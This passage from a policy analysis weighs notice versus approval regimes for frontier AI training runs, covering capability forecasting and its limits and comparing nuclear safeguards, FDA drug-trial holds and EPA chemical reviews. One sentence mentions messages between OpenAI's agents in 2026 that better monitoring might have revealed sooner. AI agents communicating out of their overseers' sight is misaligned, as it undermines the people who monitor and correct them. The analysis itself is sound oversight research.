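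| Belfield: notice | Notice of the planned run | The run could proceed; a run without notice should be halted |
| Belfield: risk assessment | Evidence on expected capabilities and risks, security, and plans for testing | Assessors could give feedback; no stated power to refuse |
| Belfield: approval | Presumably the same evidence | The run could not go ahead |

Belfield does not specify how capable models must become before the law moves to the next stage. Schuett and colleagues offer some support for the middle stage, because they assume that regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. They would start with broad principles, build the regulator's expertise and make the rules more specific over time. A reasonable test for moving to approval would be whether the forecasts in companies' earlier submissions proved accurate.

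*Certified Safe* allows for a government to require approval only before release at first, and to add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves. That would give officials experience with finished models before they had to judge training plans.

### How developers forecast performance

To predict a planned model's test scores, a developer usually starts by training a series of small models with increasing amounts of compute. Their loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, which the developer extends to the size of the planned model. The developer can then estimate these scores from the predicted loss, or fit a curve directly to the small models' scores.

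Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found the direct method more accurate, because the other one adds the errors of two predictions together. For models with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, they used this formula:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, C is the training compute, and A and α are numbers the developer fits to the small models' results. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first adjusted Q for random guessing.

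Suppose a model trained with 10^21 FLOP answers 40 per cent of the questions correctly, and one trained with 10^22 answers 55 per cent. The value of −ln Q has fallen from 0.92 to 0.60, about 35 per cent, for ten times the compute. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will be about 0.14 at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of the run in the earlier EU example. That corresponds to a score of 87 per cent. If the second model had scored 57 per cent instead, the forecast would be 90 per cent.

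Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The largest error was nearly six points, on a mathematics test.

A frontier developer would have to make forecasts for much larger models, but it could also run larger trials. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found, for one family of models and one benchmark, that forecasts were useful if the trial models used at least about a hundredth of the final model's compute. For a final run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a trial of that size would take half a day on the company's 16,000 chips.

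### Where forecasts fail

Other tests are less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others, it got worse with scale, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better.

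These results are compatible with the good forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues, who used a consistent training recipe and chose popular benchmarks. A developer also controls its own recipe, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that most forecasting methods need a family of models at several scales, or scores from many other models, and a developer with a new architecture may have neither.

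Forecasts improve once training is under way. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a program that predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. The program relies partly on the model's accuracy earlier in training, so it could help a company revise its forecasts at checkpoints but not prepare its first application, before training begins.

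Reinforcement learning causes a bigger problem, because it can greatly improve a model without changing its pre-training loss. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Before April 2026, Anthropic's models were gaining about 15.5 points a year on the index, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, so the gap between GPT-4o and o3 represents almost a year and a half of progress. An authority that approved a training run based on its expected loss could miss all of that progress.

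An official without access to a company's trial runs might extrapolate from its previous models, but the trend can change. Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months before. The earlier trend implied a gain of less than three points. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI may well have predicted this from its own experiments, which is a good reason for officials to ask for the results.

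### Forecasting dangerous abilities

The evidence that a model's abilities can be forecast before training is weakest for the abilities that would justify refusing permission. The 12 benchmarks that Krajewski and colleagues used cover subjects such as general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They don't measure whether a model can break into a company's network or help someone make a weapon. *Certified Safe* concedes that predicting capabilities from loss may not reveal abilities that appear suddenly. Forecasts from compute alone also don't account for what the developer has filtered out of the training data.

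*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) recommends loss as a common measure of progress and a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects major new capabilities once loss on OpenAI's test falls to about 0.7, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

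This argument for stopping doesn't depend on predicting a particular danger, and it has some merit. If nobody can predict what a much stronger model will do, it may be wise to wait until people can monitor it properly. But loss would be an awkward basis for the limit. Kaplan warns that companies could change their loss figure by choosing different training methods, and that a limit could push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes their loss per token look lower than OpenAI's.

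An authority assessing a model before training would have less evidence than one assessing an existing model, and even evidence about existing models can be hard to interpret. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible explanations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

### Why a forecast may justify notice but not refusal

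Suppose companies plan 100 large training runs, and five will produce a model with a dangerous ability. A forecast correctly flags four of the five but wrongly flags 15 others. If the authority asks for detailed reports on all 19, 15 of the reports will be unnecessary, but officials will know which models to test first. If it refuses permission for all 19, it will block four dangerous models and 15 harmless ones, and the fifth dangerous model will still go ahead.

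Blocking a training run also prevents officials from learning whether the forecast was right, because there is no finished model to test. If they receive a notice and the run goes ahead, they can compare the forecast with the model and do better next time.

Supporters of approval can reply that a chance of four in 19, or 21 per cent, is far too high if the harm could be catastrophic. That reply is strong if the numbers are roughly right, but they are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that forecasts of dangerous abilities are that accurate. A regulator would have to justify a refusal by the severity of the possible harm and by ignorance of its likelihood, and the same justification would apply to almost every frontier run.

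Officials can more easily justify refusing permission when the reason is something they can check before training. They can inspect a data centre, ask who has access to the weights, and see whether the company has a plan for testing checkpoints. They still need a forecast to decide how much security is enough, but it can be rough.

A conditional permission also depends less on forecasts, because the board in *Certified Safe* could let a run begin and pause it only if measurements at a checkpoint were alarming. This is the most convincing part of the proposal, although it would give little protection if a dangerous ability appeared only at the end of training, or if thieves copied the checkpoint before anyone tested it.

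### Objections to approval

If the board paused the run in the example for 30 days and all 120,000 chips sat idle, the delay would cost about $173 million at a hypothetical $2 a chip-hour, slightly more than the run itself. The company could use the chips for other work, and a review before training would cost much less if it took place while the company was still preparing. Belfield points out that companies carry out frontier runs only once or twice a year. Sharing a risk assessment that the company already makes is a small burden, but waiting for the agency's decision may not be, so companies would reasonably want a deadline.

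Approval could also favour large companies. *Certified Safe* considers this a minor problem because the threshold would exclude most small firms and the government could subsidise newcomers. That seems too optimistic. The paper also cites a projection that the cost of training a model with capabilities at the threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If the agency lowered the threshold to keep covering such models, many more small firms would need permission. Newcomers would also have less evidence to support their forecasts than established developers with years of trial runs.

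*Certified Safe* takes competition from abroad more seriously, and lists the danger to America's lead among the problems that could defeat the scheme. Strict security would protect part of that lead, because a rival that steals the weights doesn't need to train the model. Belfield would address foreign competition by requiring countries to regulate frontier training, under the supervision of a new agency, before they could import advanced chips. He assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever larger amounts of computing, and accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling otherwise. That assumption looks weaker than it did in 2024, because Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations.

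A regulator may also come to serve the companies it supervises. The FAA, the model for *Certified Safe*, is an example. In 2014 Boeing persuaded it to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX, and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems during certification. An AI agency could repeat some of a company's tests, keep other tests secret and protect whistleblowers, but it would need experts. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 people, compared with 36 in the AI Office's evaluation unit. *Certified Safe* suggests letting trusted developers run more of the tests themselves, which would reduce the staff needed but make the agency more dependent on the companies.

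Finally, opponents fear that a light duty to notify will grow into a licence. This is plausible, since Belfield openly describes that path. But each stage would need new legal powers, and the United States has so far moved the other way, from compulsory notice of planned runs to duties that mostly begin at release. The more immediate risk is that notification becomes a licence in practice, because officials who have no power to refuse keep asking questions and a company that needs their goodwill is afraid to start training. A notification law could reduce this risk by stating that the company may begin on its planned date even if officials still have questions.

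## Early notice in nuclear safeguards, drug trials and new chemicals

Governments already require early notice of new nuclear plants, drug trials and industrial chemicals. In the United States, early notice has led companies to change how they test drugs and use chemicals, largely because officials can refuse permission or halt the work. International nuclear inspectors can't stop a state from building a plant, and there is less evidence that early notice has changed plant designs. AI training differs from all three, mainly because developers can't describe a model's abilities in advance as fully as engineers can describe a plant.

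### Why nuclear inspectors wanted earlier notice

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A rule called Code 3.1 sets the deadline for a state to describe a new plant to the agency. Originally, the state had to send a completed design questionnaire at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. In practice, states sent it 30 to 180 days before.

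The IAEA had thought this was enough time to check a design and plan inspections. But *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) explains that a state could finish building a plant it never meant to declare and still comply with its agreement.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a secret nuclear weapons programme spread across Iraq. Three large facilities were at an advanced stage of construction but had not received nuclear material, so under the rule Iraq had no firm duty to report them yet. Other secret plants were already operating, in breach of Iraq's agreement. A government willing to hide those would probably have ignored an earlier deadline too. But an earlier deadline would have made an undeclared building site evidence of a violation, even if inspectors found no nuclear material there.

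In November 1991 the IAEA's staff proposed that states report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. Germany, Canada and others replied that it would be hard to know which information was relevant so early. India and Zaire thought early information would be too trivial to justify the cost of collecting it. Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, suggested sending the information in stages, and in February 1992 the IAEA's board called on states to do this:

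- When a state decides to build or authorise a plant, it reports the plant's purpose, general character, planned capacity and location.
- It sends more detail as the design develops.
- At least 180 days before construction starts, it sends a questionnaire based on the preliminary construction plans.
- At least 180 days before nuclear material arrives, it sends another questionnaire describing the plant as built.

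Staging the notices largely answers the German and Canadian objection, because the state has to report only what it should know at each stage. The same approach would suit AI training, where a developer knows its planned compute long before it knows its test results.

Draft rules from the UK government (2026) add a similar sequence for an existing plant whose operator decides to change its purpose or capacity. The operator would report the decision at once, send the final design at least 200 days before the change began, and later describe the altered plant as it was actually built.

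### Building monitoring into a plant

Inspectors need to know how much nuclear material enters a plant, how much leaves and whether anyone has diverted any in between. At Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, for example, the IAEA monitored the centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it, and the stations where the gas entered and left.

If inspectors see the plans early, they can ask for a layout that makes such monitoring easier and have equipment installed during construction. They can also examine parts of the plant that are visible only while it is being built. The 1992 decision notes that a state can most easily alter a plant during preliminary design. It also requires that any change inspectors ask for be consistent with running the plant safely and economically, and not hamper or delay construction.

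These changes make a plant easier to monitor without making it less capable. An AI authority could ask for similar changes before a training run, such as better records of what agents do or fixed dates for saving and testing checkpoints. That would be less contentious than asking a company to change its training data. With better monitoring from the start, OpenAI might also have learned sooner about the messages between its agents in 2026.

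The IAEA keeps design information confidential, so it is hard to tell how often early notice has changed a nuclear plant. But the early-notice rule had become normal by November 2009, when Iran was the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that was not following it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009).

### Iran and the Fordow plant

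Iran accepted the revised code in 2003. On 25 March 2007, the day after the UN Security Council imposed further sanctions, a government spokesman announced that the cabinet had suspended the code. World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions* reports that the suspension was to last until the Security Council returned Iran's case to the IAEA.

The IAEA considers that Iran remained bound by the code, and the EU likewise told the agency's board that it "cannot unilaterally be suspended". Iran maintains that it is not bound. The IAEA has the better argument, because Iran had agreed to the change with the agency, and a duty to give notice is of little use if a state can drop it during a dispute.

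On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. Iran said it had started the project in the second half of 2007 and expected the plant to operate in 2011. If those dates are correct, the notice was about two years late under the revised code but early under the original one. Under the original code, Iran could have waited until 5 July 2010 if nuclear material had been due to arrive on 1 January 2011.

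The start date also mattered because Iran had accepted the revised code until March 2007. If Iran had decided to build the plant before then, it would have broken the code. Satellite images showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments alleged that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. Iran replied that the site was one of several emergency centres prepared in case of attack, and that its atomic energy organisation had received the site only in 2007. The IAEA asked to see the original drawings and to speak to the project manager.

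Inspectors visited on 26 and 27 October and found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none installed. They could still check it against the design Iran had submitted, and it matched. But they had less time to plan their monitoring, and less reason to believe that Iran had no other hidden plants. The IAEA wrote to Iran asking it to confirm that it had not decided to build any.

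Iran said it wanted Fordow as a reserve because other countries were threatening to attack Natanz. This is a more serious version of the worry about leaks, since a notice that gives a plant's location could help an attacker. But several governments had learned about Fordow's design despite Iran's secrecy, and had given the IAEA detailed information about it. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, including Fordow, in June 2025, almost 16 years after Fordow's location became public.

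### When notice comes without access

Iran later resumed following the revised code but stopped again on 23 February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says that Iran was still the only such state and that the agency had received no early design information for reactors Iran had publicly announced.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day but called off the visit when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that 17 months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Without access, the IAEA could do very little with Iran's notice.

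When a state refuses access, the IAEA can report it to the Security Council, but has no power of its own to make the state comply. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Swabs that inspectors took inside the plant indicated that it had done so several times. The inspectors then asked to see two suspected waste stores. North Korea refused the agency and then the Security Council, and neither could force it to grant access.

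### Drug trials

A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application. The application describes the results of animal tests, how the company makes the drug, and the plan for the trial. The company must then wait 30 days, and may begin the trial if the FDA raises no objection in that time.

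The FDA can object by ordering a clinical hold, which its *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way. A hold can apply to only part of a trial. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) lists common reasons, including missing safety data and problems with product quality. When the FDA suspends a running trial, it may let patients keep taking the drug if stopping would be worse for them.

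Suppose a company applies to the FDA on 1 March to start a drug trial. If it hears nothing, it can start on 31 March. If the FDA orders a hold on 28 March and the company answers all the agency's concerns on 1 June, the FDA must reply by 1 July.

Holds are fairly uncommon. In the 2013 fiscal year the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9 per cent, on hold within the 30 days. The most common reasons concerned how the company made the drug or tested its quality, followed by the trial plan and then the animal tests. More than half of the 125 applications became active within a year.

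The FDA's drug centre had 380 holds in fiscal 2022, the most in 12 years, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*. That total may include holds on trials that had already started, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 125. The FDA's centre for biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies, had another 115 holds in calendar 2022.

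The number of holds understates the FDA's influence. Its rules require officials to try to settle a problem with the company before ordering a hold. The FDA says in its guidance that discussion can resolve most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate patient monitoring. If a company agrees to test patients' blood more often, for example, the notice has changed the trial, but no hold is recorded.

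This is good evidence that early notice with a power to halt can change plans. Such notice affects the trial and the manufacturing more than the drug itself, since the company has usually chosen the molecule long before it applies. The figures don't show whether the FDA was right each time, and an unnecessary hold can keep a useful treatment from patients. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reports that two members of Congress complained that the biologics centre was ordering holds over problems it might have settled by discussion.

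### New chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that plans to make or import a new chemical in the United States must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The notice identifies the chemical and states how much the company expects to produce, how people will use it and how they may come into contact with it. The company must include any safety tests it already has. The EPA has 90 days to review the notice and, according to the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, can take another 90 for good cause.

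Until June 2016 the EPA did not have to reach a decision on each new-chemical notice. *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* says that officials dropped about 80 per cent of submissions from further review and allowed the chemicals onto the market. An amendment then required a decision on every notice. According to the EPA, even if it finds that a chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may start selling it only after receiving the official letter. The amendment therefore turned a waiting period into something much closer to prior approval.

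Outcomes changed a great deal after the amendment. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* counts 40,151 notices from 1979 until the amendment. The EPA issued 1,729 consent orders, which set conditions on a chemical, equal to about 4 per cent of the notices. Companies withdrew 2,082 notices, or 5 per cent, in the face of action by the agency.

After the amendment, restrictions became the most common result:

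| Outcome of reviews completed from June 2016 to 1 November 2025 | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 790 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,055 | 45% |
| Prohibited, or not allowed until the company provides more information | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn | 489 | 21% |
| Total | 2,357 | |

EPA officials probably found more reasons for caution about new chemicals from 2016 because they had to justify every decision, not because companies had started inventing more dangerous ones. The EPA still rarely refused a chemical outright, and a federal court overturned nine of the ten refusal orders the agency issued in fiscal 2024.

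The restrictions show that notice often changes how companies may make or use a chemical. How often companies redesign the chemical itself is less clear. EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments* reports that in about 300 cases companies agreed to suspend the review and run tests that officials had requested. A withdrawn notice is harder to interpret, because the company may have found a safer alternative, given up on the product or decided it wouldn't sell.

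Reviewing everything has also caused long delays. According to the EPA, 446 notices were pending on 1 November 2025, although about a third were waiting on the company. The agency received 175 new notices in fiscal 2025 and completed 148 reviews. At that rate, it would need three years to clear the backlog even if no more notices arrived.

The EPA has a shorter procedure for chemicals that a company will make in small amounts, usually up to 10,000 kilograms a year. Since June 2016 it has completed 2,661 exemption reviews, most of them for such chemicals, and granted 79 per cent. It finished 248 in fiscal 2025, and only 137 were pending at the start of November. An AI law could likewise require a brief notice above one compute threshold and a fuller one above a higher threshold, so officials would not have to read a long file on every model.

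### How the three duties compare

| | Nuclear plants | Drug trials | New chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Decision to build or authorise a plant | Plan to test an unapproved drug on people | Plan to make or import a new chemical |
| Content | Purpose, capacity and location first; full design later | Animal tests, manufacturing and trial plan | Identity, production, uses, exposure and existing tests |
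| Waiting period | 180 days between the first questionnaire and construction | 30 days | 90 days, extendable to 180; since 2016 the company also needs a decision |
| Authority's power | Inspect, and report a state to the Security Council | Delay or suspend the trial | Set conditions, require tests or prohibit |
| Evidence of changes | The rules allow for design changes, but nobody has published a count | Most potential holds are resolved by discussion; over half of the holds from 2013 were resolved within a year | Restrictions on 45 per cent of completed reviews since 2016 |

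### Where the comparison with AI training fails

An engineer can describe a nuclear plant in enough detail for inspectors to work out roughly what it can do. The number and type of centrifuges at Fordow, for example, limited how much uranium Iran could enrich there. An AI developer can state the number of chips and the planned compute just as precisely, but officials cannot tell from these figures whether the model will be able to break into a company's network.

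New chemicals differ less sharply from AI models. A company knows exactly which molecule it wants to make, and officials can compare it with similar ones, but they may still not know whether it is toxic. The EPA often restricts such a chemical until the company provides more information. An AI authority could similarly limit how staff use a model until the company has tested it, although that wouldn't protect the weights from theft.

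Drug trials resemble AI training most closely in that nobody can be sure what a new drug will do in people. The FDA therefore lets a company give the drug to a few people, watch what happens and then expand the trial. The first 20 patients take the same drug as the next 2,000. AI developers also start small, but a small trial model is a different model from the large one and may lack its most dangerous abilities. Testing a checkpoint of the large model is closer to an early drug trial, but the model keeps changing after the test.

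Reinforcement learning can greatly change a model after pre-training, whereas a chemical's structure doesn't change after the company sends the notice. Even so, the EPA can require a new notice before a company puts a chemical to a significant new use, and the British draft would require one when an operator repurposes a nuclear plant. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, may not require a new notice when the same developer trains a model further.

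AI training also moves much faster. Iran expected the Darkhovin nuclear power plant to take four years from the start of construction to commissioning. The example company's EU run would take 49 days, so a 90-day review that began on the first day would end almost six weeks after pre-training did. If an AI authority had a backlog like the EPA's, models might be out of date before it approved them.

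Undeclared AI training is also harder to recognise than undeclared nuclear work. Satellites photographed the construction at Fordow, and swab samples from North Korea didn't match what its government had declared. A satellite can find a large data centre, but can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one. But Belfield, whose proposals for AI borrow from nuclear rules, notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods he considers has between six and 59 manufacturers. This could help officials find out which companies are able to train a frontier model, though they would still need other evidence to learn what each one was training.

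The authorities' powers also differ. The FDA can stop a trial, so drug companies have a strong reason to settle its concerns within 30 days. The EPA let most chemicals through, but companies withdrew about 2,000 notices because the agency could have restricted or blocked their chemicals. The AI Office has no express power to stop a training run, so a compute notice will probably change companies' plans less often than an FDA review does.

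The AI Office has one advantage over the IAEA, which depends on the cooperation of governments that may be hostile to it. Most frontier developers want to sell in Europe, so the Commission has more influence over a company like OpenAI than the IAEA has had over Iran, as long as the company intends to sell the model.
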